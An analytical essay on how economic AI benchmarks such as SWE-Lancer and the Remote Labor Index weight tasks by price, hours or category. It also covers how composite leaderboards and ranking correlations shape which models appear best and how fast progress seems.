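*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each job paid between $50, for fixing a bug, and $32,000, for building a new feature, for a total of $1 million. According to Discover Magazine's *Can AI Coding Systems Earn $1 Million as Freelancers?*, the jobs all came from one client, Expensify, which makes software for managing expenses.

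About half of the tasks are coding jobs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then operate the program in a browser to check whether the model's fix works. The other half are management tasks, in which the model reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and must pick the one that the original manager chose.

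Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at launch. The Decoder reported that it solved 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks and 44.9 per cent of the management tasks, and would have earned over $400,000 of the $1 million.

OpenAI has published part of the benchmark, SWE-Lancer Diamond, whose tasks are worth $500,800 in total. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives both the share of tasks solved and the dollars earned, so the same results can be weighted by task count or by dollar value. The last column divides the dollars earned by $500,800.

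| Model | Share of tasks solved | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 32.6% | $186,125 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | $138,750 | 27.7% |
| o3-mini | 10.8% | $89,625 | 17.9% |

Weighting by price raises all three scores. The tasks GPT-4.5 solved were worth about 14 per cent more than the average task, and those o3-mini solved were worth about 66 per cent more. The models rank in the same order either way, but the gaps change. GPT-4.5 solved three times as many tasks as o3-mini but earned only twice as much.

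This is surprising, since expensive software jobs ought to be harder. GPT-4.5 earned most of its money from management tasks, solving 44 per cent of them for $144,500, compared with 20 per cent of the coding tasks for $41,625. These rates imply that a little under half of the tasks are coding tasks. The coding tasks it solved were therefore worth roughly an eighth less than the average task, and the management tasks about a quarter more.

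The dollar value of a management task is also questionable. OpenAI describes each payout as the sum paid to the freelancer who completed the task, so a model that picks the right proposal seems to be credited with the price of carrying it out. If every job had four proposals, a model choosing at random would be credited with about a quarter of the money without writing any code.

By August 2025, OpenAI was reporting the coding results only in dollars. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives $112,000 for GPT-5 and $86,000 for o3. Readers can't tell from a dollar figure alone how many jobs a model can do, because $112,000 could come from 100 jobs at $1,120 or from four at $28,000. GPT-5's figure also isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.5's $41,625, because OpenAI changed the dataset in July 2025 so that the tasks no longer need an internet connection.

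Later models appear to solve most of the coding tasks. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*, a page that collects scores, lists GPT-5.3 Codex at 81.4 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 74.6 per cent. It also lists the older GPT-5 at 100 per cent, which is probably an error, so the other scores need checking too.

### The Remote Labor Index

SWE-Lancer covers one trade and one client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, aims to cover much more of the freelance market. Its benchmark has 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour, but the median cost was $200.

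Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers, who sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of a written brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for five short animations showing off a new earbud design, and another asks for an interactive dashboard about happiness in different countries. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers can't train on them.

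Three human evaluators independently compare each of the AI agent's deliverables with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the work they had commissioned. If the professional's version has minor flaws, the evaluators allow the agent similar ones. The majority judgment determines the result.

Mazeika and colleagues combine these verdicts in several ways. Let yᵢ be 1 if the agent's work on project i is acceptable and 0 otherwise, pᵢ be the professional's price, and n be the number of projects.

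- The automation rate is Σ yᵢ / n, so every project counts equally.
- Dollars earned is Σ pᵢ yᵢ. Dividing it by Σ pᵢ gives a share in which each project counts in proportion to its price.
- Autoflation is 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, cᵢ) / Σ pᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI deliverable. If no agent produces acceptable work, cᵢ is infinite and the professional's price applies.

Autoflation works like a consumer price index for a fixed basket of projects. It measures how much the cost of the whole basket falls when each project goes to the cheapest producer whose work is good enough. The table applies the three measures to an invented basket.

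| Project | Professional's price | Agent's cost | Acceptable? | Cheapest acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $40 | $60 | Yes | $40 |
| Sound effects | $160 | $10 | Yes | $10 |
| Animation | $800 | $50 | No | $800 |
| **Total** | **$1,000** | | | **$850** |

The agent completes two of the three projects, so its automation rate is 67 per cent. It earns $200 of a possible $1,000, or 20 per cent. Autoflation is 15 per cent, because the basket now costs $850 instead of $1,000. The logo adds nothing to autoflation, since the agent costs more than the designer.

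Suppose a second agent fails at the logo and the sound effects but produces an acceptable animation at a cost of $200. Its automation rate is 33 per cent, half the first agent's, but it earns $800, four times as much. Autoflation uses the best result from any agent, so it rises to 75 per cent. If prices stay fixed, adding another agent can never reduce autoflation.

On its public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines another measure, cost savings, as the percentage saved on each project, averaged across projects. The first agent saves 94 per cent on the sound effects and nothing on the logo or the animation, an average of 31 per cent. Cost savings uses the same costs as autoflation but gives a $40 logo as much weight as an $800 animation.

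### The launch results

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that carries out multi-step tasks, with an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The table gives results for the main agents, with project counts calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
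| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 0.1% |

Weighting by price lowers every score here by more than half, whereas it raises scores on SWE-Lancer. The agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects, such as logos, advertisements, audio editing and simple data visualisations. The projects Manus completed were worth $287 on average, less than half the average for the whole set.

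Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with control of a desktop computer. It completed only two projects that way but earned $858, exactly as much as Grok 4 earned from five. Unless one of the figures is a copying error, measuring by dollars instead of projects completed removes Grok 4's large lead.

Neither measure is precise at such low scores. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, six successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 5 per cent. The dollar measure is even less stable. The most expensive project cost $22,500, about 16 per cent of the total value, but completing it would add only 0.4 percentage points to the automation rate. An agent that completed only that project would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

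Mazeika and colleagues plot autoflation and describe it as close to the floor. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a summary of the paper, puts it at 4 per cent by October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the dollars earned. All the runs together, including GPT-5's second one, earned $6,626, or 4.6 per cent of the total value, so autoflation could reach 4 per cent only if the agents had completed almost entirely different projects. The average percentage saved per project could reach 4 per cent more easily, since completing ten of the 240 projects at little cost would be enough.

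Autoflation also overstates what a client would save, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking the work. In the invented basket, a client who tried the agent on everything would spend $120 on the agent and $800 on the animator, and save 8 per cent instead of 15. At launch, an agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average and an evaluator took 11.4 minutes to judge it. At $22 an hour, trying one agent on all 240 projects and checking the results once would cost about $1,570, nearly as much as the $1,720 that Manus earned. Real clients would also have no professional's version to compare the work with.

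These results may understate what the agents could do. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. Photoshop, for example, doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some of the agents used. The testers have since improved the setup, and newer models have raised the best automation rate to 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

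Those newer results used much larger budgets of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. If an agent spent $150 on a project with the median price of $200, the client would save 25 per cent. At the launch cost of $2.34, the client would save about 99 per cent, but the automation rate would be the same.

The Center for AI Safety also found that the newer models' success rates don't fall as projects take humans longer. Longer projects tend to cost more, so weighting projects by price may now lower the average score less than it did at launch.

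### Market prices and imputed wages

Unlike an imputed price, a market price doesn't require an estimate of hours, and it can reflect things that an hourly wage misses, such as a tight deadline or an unusual skill. It also shows that at least one buyer thought the work was worth the money.

In the Remote Labor Index, the logarithms of price and completion time have a correlation of 0.785, so hours account for about 62 per cent (0.785²) of the variation in log prices. Multiplying hours by a single wage would miss the rest. Brand and Burnham take the correlation as a sign that the reported hours are fairly realistic. However, the same freelancers reported both numbers, and some may have calculated one from the other.

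Some of the prices are not real payments. Mazeika and colleagues accepted either what the freelancer earned or what they considered a fair price for redoing the work. The researchers also included 33 pieces of digital work found online, whose creators supplied a price and a time. About 5 per cent of the projects have no price, so completing one raises the automation rate but not the dollars earned.

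Some of the prices may be too high, judging by the freelancers' earnings records. On average, the freelancers the researchers recruited had worked 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned $23,364, or about $10 an hour. The projects in the benchmark paid more than twice that rate. The freelancers may have offered their better-paid work as samples, or some may have overstated their prices. However, the researchers didn't adjust older prices for inflation, which would make those prices too low.

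Upwork is also a global market, where workers from countries with very different wages compete for the same jobs. GDPval's tasks are worth $398 on average and take about 7 hours, which is $57 an hour at US wages. At that rate, the 6,000 hours of work in the Remote Labor Index would be worth about $340,000 instead of $144,000.

Autoflation depends partly on whose wages set the prices. If every professional in the invented basket charged twice as much, the first agent's autoflation would rise from 15 to 16.5 per cent, because the agent would now be cheaper than the logo designer. Its share of the dollars would stay at 20 per cent, because the weights depend only on relative prices.

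Price differences between types of work change both measures. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which takes 29 hours. In an index that weighted both by price, a short legal memo could count for more than several days of animation. That weighting might suit a client deciding where to spend money, but not an animator who wants to know how much of the job AI can do.

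Market prices also exist only for work that people buy separately. An employer pays an accountant by the month, and nobody sets a price for answering a colleague's question or noticing that a figure looks wrong. Researchers can use imputed wages to value these tasks, but a benchmark based on freelance prices has to leave them out.

### The work that is missing

The Remote Labor Index also leaves out a lot of freelance work. Its projects can't require physical labour, a team, or contact with the client, which rules out tutoring and project management. It excludes most legal work, because of the personal information involved, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

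These rules probably favour AI, since they remove the parts of a job that depend on other people. Excluding content writing and related fields has the opposite effect. Mazeika and colleagues left them out because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would add little information. This is sensible for a test meant to track progress over several years, but it means that the 2.5 per cent score was never an estimate of how much freelance work AI could do. If, for example, writing made up 10 per cent of freelance projects and agents could complete 80 per cent of those, including it would have raised the launch score to about 10 per cent.

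The projects that remain are mostly design and media work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, games and audio. Music composition alone makes up about 6 per cent. Brand and Burnham attribute this mainly to the requirement that evaluators be able to judge results by looking at them. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, so the two benchmarks put most of their weight on different skills.

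Mazeika and colleagues argue that the mix of work in their benchmark is much closer to the real freelance market than that of earlier benchmarks. But they estimated the market's mix by sorting Upwork's category names, without counting the jobs in each category. They acknowledge that counting jobs would show more software work. Neither the automation rate nor the dollar total corrects for this, so each field's weight depends on how many usable projects the researchers found in it and what those projects cost.

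### Pass or fail

An agent gets no credit for a project unless a client would accept the whole deliverable. At launch, evaluators found 46 per cent of deliverables poor in quality and 36 per cent incomplete, with some overlap. Failures ranged in severity from an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one to web games that worked but had amateurish graphics.

This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether an agent can replace the freelancer entirely, but it gives no credit for partial work. If an agent builds a good 3D model but fails at the animation, a freelancer might be able to finish the job in 10 hours instead of 29. At $22 an hour, the agent has saved about $420 of labour, but its work adds nothing to any of the three measures.

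To track this kind of progress, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and say which was closer to completion. They converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of being judged better. Professionals are set at 1,000, while Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. That gap means evaluators would judge Manus's work closer to completion than Gemini's about 64 per cent of the time. Elo scores can show improvement even when every agent fails, but they aren't measured in money or time, so they can't show how much labour the better attempt would save.

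The pass mark also makes the score sensitive to evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of deliverables would agree about 95 per cent of the time, so this rate is weak evidence that they agreed on close calls. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, which should have removed most false ones. They also rechecked one comparison from each of 50 random projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With so few checks, up to 5.8 per cent of verdicts could still have been wrongful rejections, which is more than twice the best agent's score.

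An AI judge would make it cheaper to check more work, but so far AI judges haven't been accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but its scores for newer models were far too high. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators gave 6.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude and malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, a kind of computer work that AI agents still do badly.

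## Research-benchmark weights and the ranking of models

The mix of work in the Remote Labor Index depends on which freelance projects its builders could find and grade. Similarly, the mix of research benchmarks depends on which tests researchers publish. If thirty research groups publish coding tests and one publishes a legal test, averaging all the scores gives coding thirty times the weight of law. That ratio can affect which model ranks first, even though nobody chose it.

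### The work that agent benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues measured the mix for AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step in a browser, command line or other software. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark had to place the agent in an interactive environment and include at least some tasks that correspond to real work.

GPT-5 then labelled tasks with O\*NET job families (there are 23, such as management) and work activities (there are 41, such as getting information). A task could have several labels, and 77 per cent had more than one job family.

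Labelling every task would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues sampled 10,288 of them. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added few new categories, usually after about 300 tasks per benchmark. The sampling affects the results because three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68 per cent of all 72,342 tasks but only 14 per cent of the sample, so a count of every task would mostly describe those three.

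Computing and mathematics dominate the sample. Management accounts for 1.4 per cent of the labelled examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7 per cent, and legal work for 0.3 per cent. Yet Wang and colleagues classify 71 per cent of the work in architecture and engineering as digital, about the same share as in law and a lower share than in management.

The percentages are shares of 19,179 examples, more than the sample contains, presumably because a task assigned to two job families counts twice. Legal work therefore has fewer than 60 examples, spread across many benchmarks. An analyst could raise its weight to match lawyers' pay, but a pass rate of 50 per cent on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

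Wang and colleagues describe two checks of GPT-5's labels. In one, two people and the model agreed on 90.9 per cent of the job-family labels and 89.3 per cent of the activity labels for 90 random examples. In the other, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with 92 and 93 per cent of the labels. It isn't clear how the two checks relate, but both suggest that about one label in ten is debatable. Some tasks are ambiguous, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing. Errors at this rate hardly affect computing's large share, but a few dozen could double or halve the share of legal work.

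Wang and colleagues compare benchmarks' concentration on computing with computing's share of US employment, which they put at 7.6 per cent. The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, likewise places 92.4 per cent of employment outside programming. Anthropic's June report put computing at about 4 per cent of jobs. Wan and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, say computing accounts for 3.5 per cent of jobs and 39.7 per cent of benchmark effort.

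The lower figures are probably plain counts of jobs. The higher figure may come from weighting employment by how digital each occupation is, which Wang and colleagues also did. If computing jobs are almost entirely digital and about half of all work is, then 4 per cent of jobs becomes 8 per cent of digital work. The higher figure could also come from double counting, because O\*NET splits some official occupations into several job titles, and giving each title the whole occupation's employment would inflate fields with many such titles. Wang and colleagues don't show the calculation, so neither explanation is certain. If computing's share of benchmark effort is taken as 39.7 per cent, that is about 5 times its share of employment on the higher figure and about 11 times on the lower one.

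Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders' convenience, but they don't test this, for instance by comparing how difficult it is to score work in different fields. There are other reasons to test programming so heavily. They note that software is useful in many other jobs, so an agent that programs well may also speed up accounting or engineering. Their analysis also leaves out single-step tests, such as classifying a document, which they acknowledge already cover many of the neglected fields well.

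The comparison by work activity is weaker. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues describe as covering less than 5 per cent of employment, although their separate figures of 3.1 and 2.4 per cent add up to 5.5. With 41 activities, any two would cover 4.9 per cent on average. These two are therefore about average in size, and the low figure mostly reflects how finely O\*NET divides work.

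Reweighting benchmarks can't account for a capability that none of them test. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes a study that sorted the 100 most common tasks in early Claude usage data into six capabilities. Reviewing work, such as checking a report's tone, was the second most common, at 58.9 per cent (one task can involve several capabilities). None of the benchmarks major AI companies reported tested it. The study dates from the first half of 2025, and newer benchmarks include more office work. But if reviewing still has no score, an index can only leave it out or assume that models improve at it as fast as at something else.

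### How one composite sets its weights

Leaderboards that merge several tests into one score have to choose weights openly. A widely used one is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many developers' models through the same tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The last column of the table shows what the weights would be if every task counted equally.

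| Test | Content | Tasks | Weight | Weight if all tasks counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
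| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

If all tasks had equal weight, factual questions would make up more than half of the index. The category weights avoid this, but they make one physics problem count as much as 50 factual questions. Each of the four categories gets a quarter of the weight, which the methodology doesn't derive from wages or usage. Coding's share is about six times computing's share of US jobs, even without counting the scientific tasks that agents also do at a command line.

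The weights change often, so a model can move up or down between versions even if the model itself hasn't changed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its own version of GDPval 20 per cent, the largest weight of any test. Version 5.0.1 reports GDPval separately from the index. Tests that the index no longer includes made up 54 per cent of June's weight. For version 4.3, which came between the two, Artificial Analysis gave agents 30 per cent, coding 20, general ability 30 and scientific reasoning 20. Its stated reasons for the recent changes were to bring the index closer to real-world problems, add private tests that developers can't train on, and replace tests on which the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. Only the first of these reasons concerns the value of the work.

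The scale of each test also affects its influence on the ranking. Suppose an index gives half its weight to each of two tests, and models score between 20 and 80 on one and between 88 and 92 on the other. The first test can separate two models by 30 index points and the second by only 2, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the first. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts each model's Elo rating into an index component by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 200-point Elo lead is worth 10 points on that component and, because the component has a 15 per cent weight, 1.5 points on the index. With a divisor of 1,000 and the same weight, the lead would be worth 3 index points.

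Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights, as described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. A hospital choosing a model has little reason to care how well it can modify open-source software.

### When other weights change the order

Let dᵢ be model A's score minus model B's on skill i, and let wᵢ be the weight on that skill. A's lead on the index is then Σ wᵢ dᵢ. If A is ahead on every skill, the sum is positive for any set of weights. If each model is ahead on at least one skill, some weights put A first and others put B first.

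Suppose model A leads by 6 points on coding and trails by 2 on document work and by 1 on dealing with people. The invented weights from the first section give the following results.

| Weights | Coding | Document work | Dealing with people | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | 0.70 × 6 | 0.25 × (−2) | 0.05 × (−1) | +3.65 |
| Usage | 0.35 × 6 | 0.55 × (−2) | 0.10 × (−1) | +0.90 |
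| Wages | 0.10 × 6 | 0.40 × (−2) | 0.50 × (−1) | −0.70 |

An older model that trailed A by 20, 12 and 8 points would rank below A under all three sets of weights. Weights therefore mostly matter when comparing models of similar strength.

In September 2026, the two leading models were GPT-6 Astra, ahead by 2 points on Epoch AI's general index, and Claude Fable 5.1, ahead by 3 on its software engineering index. If the two scales are comparable, a weighted average ranks Fable first when the software index gets more than 40 per cent of the weight, because at 40 per cent the two leads cancel (3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6).

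### How similar the rankings are

How often models are this close depends on how similarly different tests rank them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this with a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a single model at a single setting, such as a given level of reasoning effort. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and ran the main analyses on the 96 configurations that had scores on all of them.

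Zhu classes four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The label is loose, since only GDPval attaches a wage cost to each task. In the two τ benchmarks, an agent talks to a simulated user and has to make the right changes to a database without breaking the rules.

Zhu used Spearman correlation to measure how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked models. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average across pairs was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

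A correlation of 0.79 still leaves room for a lot of movement. If a model's positions in two rankings of n models differ by d places, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

so the average of d² is (1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6. With ρ = 0.79 and n = 96, that average is about 323, and the typical move is its square root, or 18 places. A buyer who switched from one benchmark to another would see roughly the same models in the top half, but could easily see a different one in first place.

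Composites rank models more consistently than single tests because each test's peculiarities partly cancel out. If every pair of tests had a correlation of r, two composites of m tests each, with no tests in common, would have a correlation of about mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). For six tests each and r = 0.79, this is 0.96, and the typical change in a model's rank falls to about 8 places. Two composites that weight the same tests differently would usually agree more closely.

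Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from ranking older and newer models together, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu combined the twelve scores into a single general measure and found that release date explained about half of its variation. If the variation that benchmarks share were half as large among models released at the same time, and the variation specific to each benchmark stayed the same, the average correlation would fall from 0.79 to about 0.65. In a group of ten such models, a model's rank would typically differ by more than 2 places between two benchmarks. This calculation is rough, but it explains why Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same release period.

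A stable ranking is also weak evidence about the pace of progress. In another paper, Zhu removed benchmarks whose answers models may have seen in training. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly change in a price index built from the scores shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

### Whether economic benchmarks measure something different

If professional work needs an ability that exam questions don't test, giving economic benchmarks more weight should change the ranking systematically. Zhu looked for such an ability with factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. General ability would be one factor, and a second should appear if the economic benchmarks shared something beyond it.

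Random variation can also look like a factor, so Zhu generated random tables of the same size and kept only factors larger than random data would usually produce. The first factor explained as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, above its threshold of 1.8. The second explained as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, below its threshold of 1.6. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, still only one factor was above the threshold. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore have no factor of their own.

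With only 96 configurations, this test could easily miss a modest second ability. Zhu also made the analysis produce three factors, and all four economic benchmarks then depended mostly on the same one. However, AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and a harder version of Terminal-Bench also depended mostly on that factor, and more strongly than either τ benchmark did. Zhu had originally planned to class the harder Terminal-Bench as economic too. The factor may reflect skill at multi-step computer work, but that wouldn't explain why the factual test depends on it.

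Zhu also tested whether the scores contain useful information that a simple average loses. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. Zhu fitted each method on four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every configuration had been tested. If the benchmarks measured only one ability, the three factors should predict no better than the average.

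The average explained 77 per cent of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, using the three factors instead of the average reduced the average squared error from about 0.225 to 0.188, an improvement of 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). For τ²-Bench alone, the interval for the improvement includes zero.

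These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of its coefficients to avoid fitting noise. A similar linear method gave almost the same improvement. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which use a series of thresholds to split the configurations into groups and predict from each group's mean. The three factors did worse than the average with these two methods, by 0.23 and 0.18.

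The linear result is probably the better guide, because the tree methods were less accurate even when using the average alone, and 96 configurations is very little data for them. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified which method to use, so choosing ridge afterwards weakens the result. It is some evidence of a small effect, but a larger dataset could easily overturn it.

The improvement also isn't specific to economic benchmarks, since with ridge regression the three factors predicted the other eight benchmarks better too, by 0.048 on average. This suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability, but it doesn't show that any of them is economic. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark always included the other three. Hiding all four at once would better test whether academic tests can replace them, but Zhu didn't do this.

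Individual models can still score far from the prediction. Ridge regression on the three factors explained 88 per cent of the variation in GDPval scores, but a version of Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored well below their predictions. Giving GDPval more weight would move these models even if most of the ranking stayed the same.

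### Rankings on individual work activities

Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover only a small part of paid work. Wan and colleagues built EconEvals, a much broader set, from O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, such as writing computer code or maintaining medical records.

The researchers started with 4.5 million public chatbot conversations. Comparing every conversation with every activity would have taken more than 9 billion judgments, so they used a text-similarity search to find the 200 most promising activities and, for each related task, the 300 conversations that matched best. Language models checked the matches in six rounds and removed homework, jokes and questions that a text-only model couldn't answer.

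The search produced at least 50 queries for each of 143 activities, or 7 per cent of all activities. In a sample of 50 matches, 91 per cent were correct. Wan and colleagues estimate that a much deeper search would cost about 300 times as much and still cover only 39 per cent of activities. Even then, tests drawn from public conversations would leave out most work activities.

Wan and colleagues used language models to write the remaining queries. GPT-5-mini played a worker with an invented employer and career, and had to supply a prompt that had saved 90 to 100 per cent of the time on a task. GPT-5.2 then checked that someone in that occupation would really do this and that the prompt included the necessary information. If a prompt failed, they asked for one that saved less time. This gave them queries for essentially every activity, but they have used these queries to score models on only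 40 activities. They have also scored models on 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations.

The ten models tested included GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some smaller, cheaper ones. A language model judged whether each answer was better or worse than o3-mini's answer to the same query.

The rankings were similar across activities. On 500 random public queries, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, tied for first place. On the 143 work activities taken from real conversations, it was clearly first. It led on 35 of the 37 activities where any model had a statistically clear lead, and no model had a clear lead on the other 106. Almost any weights on the 143 activities would therefore keep it at the top.

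Wan and colleagues tested whether ranking models only on activities that people already bring to chatbots is misleading. They used synthetic queries for 20 activities covered by the public conversations and 20 that weren't. The average rank correlation between the two groups was 0.86, so the ranking was much the same for activities missing from the public data. But the average correlation between real and synthetic queries for the 20 covered activities was only 0.67. How the queries were written seems to have affected the ranking more than which activities they covered, although with 50 queries per benchmark some of the difference is probably noise.

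Activities also differ in how well they distinguish between models. Models' scores were further apart on the work activities than on the random public queries. Among the synthetic benchmarks, the gaps were largest for giving instructions or advice and smallest for checking work or maintaining records. An index with equal weights on advising and record-keeping would therefore rank models mostly by their advising scores. A company that mostly needs record-keeping could sensibly choose the cheapest model.

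Wan and colleagues also tested whether their synthetic benchmarks predict GDPval scores in the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In a ranking of ten models, a model's place would typically differ by a little over two between the synthetic benchmark and GDPval. The average is only just above the roughly 0.65 needed to rule out chance with ten models, and the correlation must be lower than average in some occupations. The synthetic benchmarks predicted GDPval scores as well as or better than general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, but not all the differences were statistically significant.

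Rankings of the newest models may agree less. The ten models include pairs such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, where the larger model should do better on nearly any kind of work. Wan and colleagues left out some expensive frontier models to save money, so their results don't cover comparisons between the most closely matched models. Using language models as judges may also make the rankings look more alike, since a bias toward long answers, for example, would favour the same models on every activity.

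## How the measured pace of progress changes with the weights

Two tests can rank models in nearly the same order and still show very different rates of improvement, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models. For example, the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index ranked models much as human evaluators did, with a correlation of 0.90. The judge's scores rose by a factor of about six, from about 3 per cent for a group of earlier models to 18.8 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The human evaluators' scores rose by a factor of 2.5, from 3.3 to 8.3 per cent.

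The same thing happens between benchmarks. The table compares four models on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index and on the Remote Labor Index. The Artificial Analysis scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the Remote Labor Index scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

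| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.3% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But half of the index's 16-point range lies between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while 85 per cent of the Remote Labor Index's range lies between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The gaps also depend on the models' settings. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting. At a lower setting it scores 62, level with its closest rivals.

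### Scores over time

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November it was 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. The leading model, Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

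Early reports of the July result, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave a completion rate of 16.1 per cent. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 before evaluators could finish. Even if the model had failed all of the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent.

The Center for AI Safety describes the trend as a doubling every three months. This matches the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. But as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't go above 100, so 41.3 per cent can double only once more.

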